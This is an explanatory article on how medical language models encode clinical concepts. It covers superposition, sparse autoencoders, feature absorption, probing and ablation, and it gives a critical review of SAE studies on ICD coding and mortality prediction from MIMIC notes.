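# How medical language models encode clinical knowledge: polysemantic neurons, distributed concepts and sparse features

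## How models hold more medical concepts than they have neurons

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers have built or adapted such models to answer medical questions, assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes, forecast the course of a patient's illness and write up X-rays. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, observe that medicine has no established way of checking how a model arrived at a decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying what the numbers inside a network represent and what the network does with them. One difficulty is choosing which unit to study, because clinicians think in named concepts such as sepsis, loop diuretics or shortness of breath, and the numbers inside a model seldom match these one to one.

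Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long term like "cardiomegaly" usually takes several. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the path between the layers to a shared memory. Each layer reads the running list, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running list is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens, so the numbers for "failure" come to depend on whether "heart" or "renal" came before it. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

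An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer, and a neuron is any single number in that list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses "neuron" more strictly, for numbers in places such as the inside of an MLP, where a function acts on each number separately. That gives some reason to expect a single number to have a meaning by itself. The residual stream has no such function. An engineer could rotate all its directions and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though its individual numbers were completely different. So there is little reason to expect a single neuron in the residual stream to represent a concept such as pneumonia.

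### Polysemy, polysemanticity and distributed encoding

Polysemy is a property of words. "Discharge" can mean leaving hospital or fluid from a wound, and its embedding is the same in both cases. Attention can use the surrounding tokens to distinguish the two senses, so later layers can produce different activations for each.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The same terms apply to features, which can also be polysemantic, as discussed later. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical polysemantic neuron in a very small language model with 512 MLP neurons. It responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity is different from ambiguity in words. A model could distinguish the two senses of "discharge" without error using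 neurons that also respond to football scores.

In distributed encoding, many units encode one concept. This is the same mismatch between concepts and units, described from the concept's side. The term "distributed" is vague unless one specifies what the concept is distributed over.

A model can spread one concept over many neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a direction in their model's activations that tracked Arabic script, and 27 neurons contributed to it with a weight of at least 0.1. The neuron that correlated best with this direction responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic was only a small part of that mixture, so anyone inspecting the model one neuron at a time would have missed it.

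A concept can also be spread across several features. Researchers learn a dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations in the hope of finding cleaner units than neurons. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary of 4,096 features for the same model had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. The number of features per concept therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

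Concepts can also be spread over layers. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an early layer might add the information that a patient has chest pain and a raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), and a later one might combine these into the concept of a heart attack. Metzger and colleagues point out that researchers have to train a separate dictionary for each layer they want to examine, and that each dictionary covers only its own layer. A concept that is clear at layer 20 may be absent from layer 5, so a dictionary trained on layer 5 would not find it.

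### Superposition

Why would a concept spread over neurons in the first place? Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates two reasons that older literature tends to run together. One is composition. A network may represent "green" and "square" separately and describe a green square by activating both, much as a clinical model might build "left femoral fracture" out of a side, a bone and an injury. The other is superposition, in which unrelated items share neurons because there are more items than neurons. Sixteen coloured shapes need sixteen neurons if each shape gets its own, but only four on-off neurons if every shape gets its own pattern, just as four bits can count sixteen things. The two compete for the same room: the dense pattern code works only so long as the shapes do not have to appear together. (Olah mentions and sets aside a trivial further case, the rotated code,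 where each concept has its own direction and the directions merely fail to line up with the neurons.)

A small example shows superposition at work. Suppose a model has activations of two numbers and must keep track of three concepts. It gives each a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- sepsis: (1, 0)
- asthma: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fracture: (−0.5, −0.87)

The model stores a concept by adding the concept's direction to the activation. It reads the concept back by taking the dot product of the activation with that direction (multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the products), then applying ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

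If only sepsis is active, the activation is (1, 0). The dot products are 1 for sepsis, −0.5 for asthma and −0.5 for fracture. Setting the negative values to zero gives readings of 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If sepsis and asthma are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right two concepts appear at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and all three readings are 0.

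Fitting three concepts into two dimensions works well only if the concepts rarely coincide. If each appears on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about one token in 3,400, so the model loses almost nothing by sharing dimensions. If each is instead active on half of all tokens, two or more coincide half the time, and the scheme is useless. It therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most concepts are inactive most of the time. Clinical text is probably less sparse than ordinary prose, since hospital patients tend to have several conditions at once.

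Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements unaided. Their network takes a list x of made-up concepts, compresses it with a matrix W into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to recover the original with the same matrix transposed:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where b is a learned offset. They gave it five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions. When concepts were usually active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it stored all five, laid out as a pentagon.

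Training rewards the network for representing one more concept and penalises it for interference, the false reading that arises when two directions overlap. In a network without the ReLU, the penalty always outweighs the reward, and the number of stored concepts never exceeds the number of dimensions. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no penalty as long as only one concept is active at a time, because the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. All the overlaps in the sepsis example are negative, so the network perfectly recovers any concept that is active alone.

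Real models have far more than two dimensions, so the directions that represent different concepts can overlap much less. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in d dimensions, its typical size is about 1/√d. At 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of seven or eight billion parameters, that is 1/64, so reading one concept while an unrelated one is active gives an error of under 2 per cent. Errors from several concepts have random signs and partly cancel, so sixteen other active concepts would produce an error of about 6 per cent, and a hundred about 16 per cent. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension, which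 leaves enough room for every disease, drug and symptom a clinician can name.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which findings from their toy networks would carry over. Some evidence supports the hypothesis's premises. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) measured how few directions are needed to reconstruct the activations of several small models, including BERT and GPT-2. The activations were sparser than control data, especially in the first and last layers. This supports the idea that only a few directions are active for each token, but it doesn't show that the recovered directions are the ones the model itself uses. The geometry seen in the toy networks has less support. Features learned from real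 models cluster by related meaning instead of spreading as far apart as they can, according to the work that Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) review and extend in *The Geometry of Concepts*.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token after A perfectly but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors the mixed neuron. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists noise and certain training penalties as other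 possible causes, citing Lecomte and colleagues. So if a neuron in a clinical model responds to both dialysis and dosage tables, that is good evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit to study, but only weak evidence of superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers should be able to recover that set. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. Two groups argued for using SAEs on language models within weeks of each other: Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers run the language model on a lot of text, save its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct each one as a sum of a few learned directions. This training does not change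 the language model.

The encoder comes first. It takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

c = ReLU(Ex + b)

The matrix E has one row per feature. The list c is much longer than x and, after the cut at zero, should be mostly zeros.

The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to produce a reconstruction x̂:

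x̂ = Dc + b′

The columns of D are the feature directions, and together they are the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets b and b′ to make the following quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which adds to the loss for every active feature; α sets its weight. The designer also chooses m, the number of features, but gives the SAE no medical labels or list of concepts to find.

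Bricken and colleagues decomposed their 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, using eight billion saved activations. Less than a year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Explained variance, a common measure of success, is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers, but it can overstate how well a dictionary works. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with their reconstructions, the model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the information the dictionary missed evidently mattered to the predictions.

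As a side effect, the sparsity penalty shrinks the strength of every feature, including those that should be fully on. Later designs mostly change how an SAE limits the number of active features.

- TopK, the design of Gao and colleagues, keeps the k largest strengths for each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for activation and passes on only the strengths above it.
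- Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the first features must give a passable reconstruction by themselves and the later ones add detail.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that reconstruction quality alone cannot be used to rank sparse autoencoder designs, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss the structure researchers hoped to find.

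Suppose an SAE trained on the example of three concepts in two dimensions has learned three features, which point along the sepsis, asthma and fracture directions. For a token with sepsis alone, x is (1, 0). Ideally, the encoder returns strengths of 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. Each feature responds to one concept, whereas the first neuron responds to all three, with a value of 1 for sepsis and −0.5 for both asthma and fracture. The penalty lowers the sepsis feature's strength, because the loss is smallest at 1 − α/2. With α at 0.2, the strength is 0.9. A TopK SAE with k set to 1 would give a strength of 1.

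For a token with both sepsis and asthma, x is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 0.5 for each of these concepts and 0 for the third, so the SAE identifies the right concepts, but the decoder rebuilds x as (0.25, 0.43), which is half its original magnitude.

### Splitting, absorption and the naming of features

If the same SAE gets a fourth feature, it lowers its loss the most by pointing that feature along (0.5, 0.87) and reserving it for tokens with sepsis and asthma together. If the encoder also doubles its weights and subtracts 1, so that each strength is ReLU(2 × dot product − 1), the SAE exactly reconstructs sepsis alone, asthma alone, fracture alone and the sepsis-asthma pair, with a single feature active each time. But this can mislead a clinician, because the "sepsis" feature is now inactive for a patient who has both sepsis and asthma.

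Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and distinguished it from feature splitting. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a concept among several features, each of which still makes sense. For example, they found one feature for tokens that start with a small "l" and another for a capital "L"; a medical dictionary might divide diabetes into type 1 and type 2. A reader can still recover the whole concept by combining the features. In absorption, a feature appears to track a general concept but does not activate in some cases where the concept is present, because a more specific feature activates instead.

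The leading example comes from a dictionary of features for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S", and as a classifier it reached an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected; 1 is perfect). It did not respond to the token "short", but a feature for that word did, and this second feature also carried the missing first-letter information. It pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the first feature, but fired about five times as hard.

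To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data built from four known directions. When the four were active independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one was active only if another was, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two. So hierarchy, where one concept implies another, triggers absorption. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it. Medical knowledge is full of such hierarchies. Sepsis implies infection and asthma implies lung disease, and an "infection" feature that doesn't activate on "sepsis" could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the infection.

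An SAE returns numbered directions, or features, that someone has to name. The simplest way is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and look for what they share. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a method from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a description built around the number 5. SAE features scored higher than neurons on average, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

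Labels of both kinds tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" still scores highly. The remedy is to test a label on near misses, which for a "heart failure" feature would include kidney failure and heart attack. Even experts may label the same feature differently. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin", which one physician might call myocardial infarction and another unstable angina, although the two diagnoses call for different treatment.

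### Reading a concept and showing that the model uses it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. Researchers fit it on some labelled tokens or notes and test it on others. They often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple rule can detect. Sawant and Krejčí stress that it does not show whether or how the model uses that information.

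The three-concept model makes the gap easy to see. A probe that looks along (0.5, 0.87) gives sepsis and asthma a score of 0.5 each and fracture a score of −1, so it detects "sepsis or asthma" without a single mistake on tokens with one concept. The model has no such concept. Olah makes the same point with a network that has a separate neuron for every coloured shape: a probe for "red" works perfectly, although nothing in the network stands for red. With hospital data there is a more ordinary risk as well. A probe for sepsis may be picking up signs of intensive care, because the two so often go together. (Probes remain the natural yardstick for dictionaries, and whether an SAE adds anything to them is a question for experiments.)

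Researchers have to intervene in a model to learn what it uses. In ablation, they remove a feature, a neuron or a whole layer and record what the model then gets wrong. When Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating a feature for "short" damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the feature's "starts with S" component, ablating the rest had little effect, which is good evidence that the model was using that component to name the letter. A null result is harder to interpret, because a model with two routes to the same answer may lose one and show no change.

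Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model completes with "Bob", and paired each with a version that used a different name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob. They copied the strengths of a few features from the second run into the first and measured how far the prediction shifted towards Vanessa. Fewer SAE features than directions from a standard statistical decomposition were needed to produce the same shift. A medical version would swap "penicillin allergy" for "no known allergies" and look for the features that change the prescription.

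In steering, researchers push a model's output towards a concept by adding a direction to its activations as it runs, or by holding a feature at a high value. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to its highest observed value after a prompt of plain numbers, and the resulting text matched their interpretation of the feature. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction when researchers impose it, but the model may never produce that state on its own.

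Successful patching can mislead in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction had two parts. One correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output; the other could influence the output but was normally dormant. Patching linked the two and changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using. There is also a more mundane error. If an experimenter replaces an activation with an edited reconstruction, the result mixes the effect of the edit with everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The correction is to change only the difference:

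x′ = x + D(c′ − c)

Here c holds the feature strengths before the edit and c′ holds those after it. The edit leaves the unreconstructed remainder unchanged. Even with that precaution, the experiment shows only what the edit does, so a claim about how the unedited model reaches its answer needs further evidence.

### Hospital data, diagnosis codes and the models

Much of the work on medical models relies on MIMIC, a family of de-identified datasets from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012, with notes, laboratory values, prescriptions and vital signs. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008 and also covers the rest of the hospital, and MIMIC-CXR adds chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports. Researchers get access after training in handling patient data, so different groups can work on the same records. But a good part of what the field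 knows therefore reflects the patients, abbreviations and writing habits of one hospital.

Labels often come from ICD codes, the entries in the International Classification of Diseases that trained coders assign to a patient encounter. The American version of the tenth revision has about 70,000 diagnosis codes, grouped into chapters. Unspecified sepsis is A41.9, in the chapter on infections; asthma is J45, under respiratory diseases; and a broken femur is S72, under injuries. Researchers can use this hierarchy to test whether a model separates chapters, or diseases within a chapter, but this kind of hierarchy also produces absorption. The codes exist largely for billing, and a patient can have a disease that nobody coded, so a probe that is marked wrong for finding asthma in an uncoded note may be right.

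Medical models fall into several kinds. Some assign ICD codes to discharge summaries. Others answer medical questions, including general-purpose models and models trained further on medical text. A third kind takes no prose as input. Its tokens are the events in a patient's record, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, in date order, and it predicts the next event. Radiology models turn patches of an image into activations and write the report. An SAE needs only activations, so the same method applies to all of these models, but each feature has to be named from the model's input, which may be a sentence, a sequence of codes or a grey patch at the base of a lung.

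## Medical coding: clinical concepts stored in ordinary words

Language models can propose many of the ICD codes for a hospital stay, but anyone checking a code needs to know what evidence the model used. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), an early application of sparse autoencoders to clinical text, begins with a seemingly absurd example in which "and" was among the most heavily weighted words when a model assigned code 998.59, postoperative wound infection.

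The model, PLM-ICD, uses a medical version of RoBERTa with 110 million parameters. RoBERTa is an encoder that reads text in both directions and produces an activation of 768 numbers for each token. A separate mechanism turns these activations into codes. Wu and colleagues used a cleaned version of MIMIC-III, with 38,427 notes for training and 8,750 for evaluation. Its labels come from the ninth revision of the ICD, so the codes look different from the tenth-revision ones given earlier.

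Label attention assigns the codes. For each code, it gives every token in the note a weight, averages the tokens' activations using those weights, and passes the average to a final layer that computes the code's probability. Developers of coding systems often present the tokens with the largest weights as the model's evidence, but a word such as "and" is useless as evidence of a wound infection.

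### How "and" can hold a wound infection

Label attention computes its weights from last-layer activations, and by then the activation for "and" also contains information from the tokens around it.

Language models may store more context in function words than in other words. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations across all layers. In the OPT, Phi and Llama model families, determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. Deleting stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and") from a multiple-choice exam also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 43.0 to 36.5 per cent, though some of that drop could be because the text was no longer grammatical.

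*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) offers a possible reason. Frequent words with little meaning of their own may need to take in information from context before they can contribute much to the output. This is a hypothesis, and neither work tested a medical encoder. RoBERTa reads the words after "and" as well as those before it, so it has more context available to store at that word than a model that reads only from left to right.

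Wu and colleagues trained SAEs on the last-layer activations, which they call token embeddings. Their dictionaries have 6,144 features, eight times the number of neurons. When they decomposed the activation for "and" in the wound note, one of the active features represented failed wound healing. If that is right, it made sense for label attention to give the token weight, because its activation contained clinical information that the word "and" does not convey.

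They attribute the odd highlight on "and" to polysemantic neurons. Polysemanticity would explain why nobody could read the wound concept from a single neuron, but not how the concept came to be stored in "and". Attention could copy wound information into neighbouring tokens even in a model with a separate neuron for every concept.

A wound-healing feature from an earlier dictionary shows how messy these features can be. Its strongest tokens include "dehiscence" (a surgical wound coming open), "wound" and "breakdown", but also "and", "first", "name", "sex", "service" and "summary", all at nearly the same strength. Several of these look like parts of the headings and name placeholders in a hospital note. The codes linked to the feature are also narrower than its label. They cover reopened surgical wounds, repair of the chest wall and mediastinitis (an infection in the space between the lungs),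 which suggests a chest wound that failed to heal after surgery. Code 998.59 is not among the eleven listed codes. Wu and colleagues replaced this dictionary because they considered it badly trained. Its training data included padding, the blank tokens that fill out short notes.

### Linking features to codes by ablation

To find out which codes a feature affects, Wu and colleagues remove it. For a token with activation x, an active feature i has a strength fᵢ and a direction hᵢ. They subtract its contribution:

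x̃ = x − fᵢhᵢ

They then run the rest of the model on x̃ and compute the drop in probability for every code:

δᵢ = p(x) − p(x̃)

The vector p contains one probability per code, so δᵢ is a list of several thousand drops. The codes with the largest drops become the feature's linked codes. In the earlier dictionary, a depression feature was linked most strongly to code 311 (depressive disorder), at 0.74. Because the procedure keeps the largest drops it finds, a single unusual note may put a code on a feature's list.

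Ideally, removing a feature would change only the codes related to it. To measure this, Wu and colleagues divided the drop in the model's most likely code by the total change, up or down, in all the others. Their method, AutoCodeDL, combines the dictionary with label attention, so they ablated features only in the tokens that label attention highlighted. The ratio was 0.326 for the SAE with the usual L1 penalty.

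They compared it with four other ways of dividing up an activation:

- Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, scored 0.318.
- Treating each neuron as its own feature scored 0.273.
- Random directions scored 0.002. They lowered the top code just as much as the SAE did but disturbed many other codes.
- Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, barely changed any prediction. Its training had been unstable, so it makes a weak comparison.

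Deleting the whole highlighted token scored 0.316, so the SAE was hardly more precise on this measure. Most of the precision came from label attention, without which the same SAE scored 0.005.

### What the 91 per cent on stop words measures

For the paper's best-known result, Wu and colleagues collected 12,891 cases where label attention had highlighted a stop word for some code. For each case, they found the word's features with activations above the 96.5th percentile for that token and listed the ten codes most closely linked to each feature. A case counted as a success if one of these lists included the code for which the word was highlighted. The L1 dictionary succeeded in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for single neurons, 53 for PCA, 40 for ICA and 37 for random directions.

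A second type of SAE, SPINE, reached 89 per cent. It replaces the L1 penalty with terms that push each feature's strength towards either 0 or 1. The paper gives the size of the sample of notes used to build the lists as 8,000 in the main text but 1,600 in the appendix.

In this test, a single list of ten codes chosen at random would contain the right one about 0.3 per cent of the time, because the model can assign at least 3,681 codes. But each token gets one list per strongly activated feature. For the methods with 768 features, the top 3.5 per cent is about 27 features, which gives up to 270 codes. For a dictionary of 6,144 features, it could be as many as 215 features and 2,150 codes, more than half of those available. The real number is probably much smaller, because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, but the SAEs may still have had more chances to succeed than the methods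 they beat.

The 37 per cent for random directions is far above chance, since even 27 lists of randomly chosen codes with no overlap would contain the right code only about 7 per cent of the time. The same common codes probably appear on many lists and are also the codes for which label attention highlights stop words. A fairer control would give the random encoder as many lists per token as the SAE. Without that control, it's hard to say how much of the gap between 37 and 91 per cent comes from better features.

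The test also doesn't involve a clinician's judgement. A success means a feature active in the stop word can affect the code the model highlighted that word for. This is useful evidence about the model, but the feature could still be impossible to name or respond to several unrelated things. The abstract describes the result as revealing the hidden meanings of over 90 per cent of medically irrelevant tokens, which is more than the test can show.

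*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) evaluates explainable coding systems on data that includes the textual evidence for each code, so an explanation has to match what a person would point to. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) found that training a coding model to withstand adversarial changes to its input made its explanations more plausible. Some odd highlights in a model's explanations may therefore come from how it was trained and have no hidden clinical meaning.

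### Tests with medical experts and steering

Wu and colleagues tested whether people could interpret the features by showing a physician and a medical scientist in training five tokens: the four that activated a feature most, with their contexts, and one chosen at random. The experts had to pick out the random token, and guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. They succeeded for 49 per cent of L1 features and 56 per cent of SPINE features, but also for 44 per cent of random directions. With about 100 features per method, the L1 dictionary's five-point advantage over random directions could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also ran the test on every feature using a medical version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. It succeeded for 46 per cent of L1 features and 39 per cent of random directions, a clearer but still modest difference.

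The examples vary just as much. One SPINE feature responds to "afib", "a fib" and "atrial fibrillation", three ways of writing the same heart-rhythm disorder. Another responds to food, fluids, gastric emptying and pneumothorax (air around a lung). Wu and colleagues count it as interpretable because raising it makes the code for acidosis more likely, but it looks more like a polysemantic feature. They found no theme in a third feature.

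In the steering test, they fed the model only padding, set one feature at a time to a strength of 50, and recorded which codes rose in probability by at least 0.5. SPINE features could raise 3,681 codes, but so could random directions, so this result alone is little evidence that the features are meaningful. Fifty is also a very large value, since strengths in the published examples from the earlier dictionary stay below 0.5. For a more informative test, they rebuilt each feature's list of linked codes from the steering results and repeated the stop-word test. SPINE succeeded in 89 per cent of cases and random directions in 26 per cent.

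| Result | L1 SAE | SPINE SAE | ICA | PCA | Single neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words matched, lists from ablation | 91% | 89% | 40% | 53% | 61% | 37% |
| Odd one out found by experts | 49% | 56% | 45% | 41% | 45% | 44% |
| Odd one out found by Llama 3 | 46% | 44% | 37% | 29% | 39% | 39% |
| Codes raised by steering | 3,449 | 3,681 | 0 | 511 | 1 | 3,681 |
| Stop words matched, lists from steering | 55% | 89% | 29% | 32% | 26% | 26% |

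SPINE's 89 per cent in the last row is the strongest evidence that its features correspond to groups of related codes, since two different interventions gave similar results. The L1 dictionary did much worse there, although it scored highest on the original stop-word test. Only 1,353 SPINE features could raise a code this far, fewer than the number of codes they affected. Wu and colleagues conclude that features probably represent broader concepts than individual codes. Later work on larger models uses whole ICD chapters as labels.

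A companion paper, *DILA* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), makes the dictionary part of the coding model. It replaces the hidden calculation inside label attention with a table that has a row for each feature and a column for each code. The table's initial values come from running each code's written description through the SAE. A reader can look up how strongly a feature counts towards a code without ablation. But further training adjusts the dictionary and the coding model together, so the features no longer describe an existing, unchanged model.

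### Features that encode note templates

The headings among the wound feature's strongest tokens suggest that some features may also track how a note is laid out. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) looked for such features and suppressed them during training, using a method called Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST). Their models use discharge notes from intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The dataset has 49,832 notes, and the patient died within that period in about 1,830 cases.

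Mu and Chen used two encoders, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which accept up to 512 and 4,096 tokens respectively. They trained SAEs on two layers of each, mostly with 8,192 features. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to label what each feature encoded and whether it related to mortality, based on the ten passages that activated it most. They ran this three times and suppressed a feature only if every run classified it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and unrelated to mortality.

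The suppressed features include ones for line breaks, semicolons in lists, tick boxes, the transition from a "response" section to a "plan" section, and the placeholders that replace patients' names and dates. At least one may be clinically meaningful, because it responds to phrases that refer the reader to details elsewhere, and its example passage includes "unchanged from admission", which is information about the patient.

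Mu and Chen suppress the features with the same subtraction as Wu and colleagues, but apply it to many features at once and throughout training. They keep the layers up to the SAE fixed and train those above it to predict mortality from the edited activations. Any trace of the template that the SAE fails to capture still reaches the later layers.

The AUC rose from 0.832 under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.858 with a TopK dictionary at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT. Four of the eight main comparisons showed a statistically significant gain in AUC, and three showed a slight fall. F1 improved in all eight at a fixed threshold of 0.5, in one case from 0.20 to 0.32. But when Mu and Chen chose the best threshold for each model on separate data, none of the F1 improvements was significant. Much of the F1 gain therefore seems to come from a shift in the risk scores, with little improvement in distinguishing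 higher-risk from lower-risk patients.

The scores became better calibrated, meaning closer to actual death rates, in seven of the eight comparisons, but their calibration was still poor. Even the best-calibrated Longformer in the main results had an average error of 0.22, on test data where only 3.6 per cent of notes preceded a death. Mu and Chen also tried deleting the artefacts from the text before training. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, this gave an AUC of 0.855, almost as good as CAST, but it helped less consistently elsewhere.

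To check that the choice of features mattered, they blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT. Predictions improved when they blocked artefact features and worsened when they blocked mortality-related ones. Removing relevant evidence predictably does harm, so blocking the same number of randomly chosen features would have been a more informative control.

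Some template features seem to have survived. Mu and Chen estimate each remaining feature's influence by multiplying its strength by how steeply the mortality score changes along its direction, then summing over the note. In 30 test notes, the resulting rankings closely matched those from removing the features. Plausible influences include palliative care, which raises predicted risk, and walking independently, which lowers it. But a feature they label "COPD exacerbation", after a chronic lung disease, has an example passage that reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", followed by "drainage". That sounds like standard advice to surgical patients on when to call a doctor. Another influential feature responds to the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure". A soft abdomen also raises the predicted risk of death, even though it is a normal finding.

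These cases suggest that Gemini labelled too many features as mortality-related. It gave that label to 71 to 80 per cent of all features, which protected them from suppression. Template and clinical content can also be hard to separate. The feature for walking independently responds to a standard line in the note, "activity status: ambulatory - independent", which is part of a form but also provides a good deal of information about the patient's health.

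Mu and Chen also tested their models, without further training, on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III. The best-calibrated model in every setting used CAST, and the AUC of the layer-11 ClinicalBERT model rose from 0.826 to 0.842. For Longformer at layer 8, the AUC fell slightly with all three types of SAE. These notes come from the same hospital, the SAEs had trained on 120,000 notes from MIMIC-III, and the two datasets overlap in time, so some admissions may appear in both. Mu and Chen say this is not a test of distribution shift. It is still unknown whether suppressing template features helps at a hospital with different templates, or with real names in place of placeholders.

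## Dictionaries trained on medical text, and tests of what they find

An SAE's features depend on its training text as well as on the language model. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on hospital notes, but researchers who study larger models often use public dictionaries trained on general text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on medical text alone and compared them with general ones for the same models.

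They used two versions of Google's Gemma-2, with two billion and nine billion parameters, and took activations from the residual stream after layer 20. The general dictionaries came from GemmaScope, Google's public collection of SAEs for these models. They trained the medical SAEs, which used the JumpReLU design, on about 195,000 questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. About 183,000 of the questions came from medical entrance exams and 10,200 from American licensing exams. Dictionaries for the larger model ranged from 16,384 features to about a million.

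The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than GemmaScope at every level of sparsity. O'Neill and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or a relative gain. If GemmaScope explained 70 per cent of the variance, a medical dictionary would explain 85 to 90 per cent if the figures are percentage points, and about 81 to 84 per cent if they are a relative gain. Replacing the language model's real activations with reconstructions also worsened its predictions less when the reconstructions came from the medical dictionaries.

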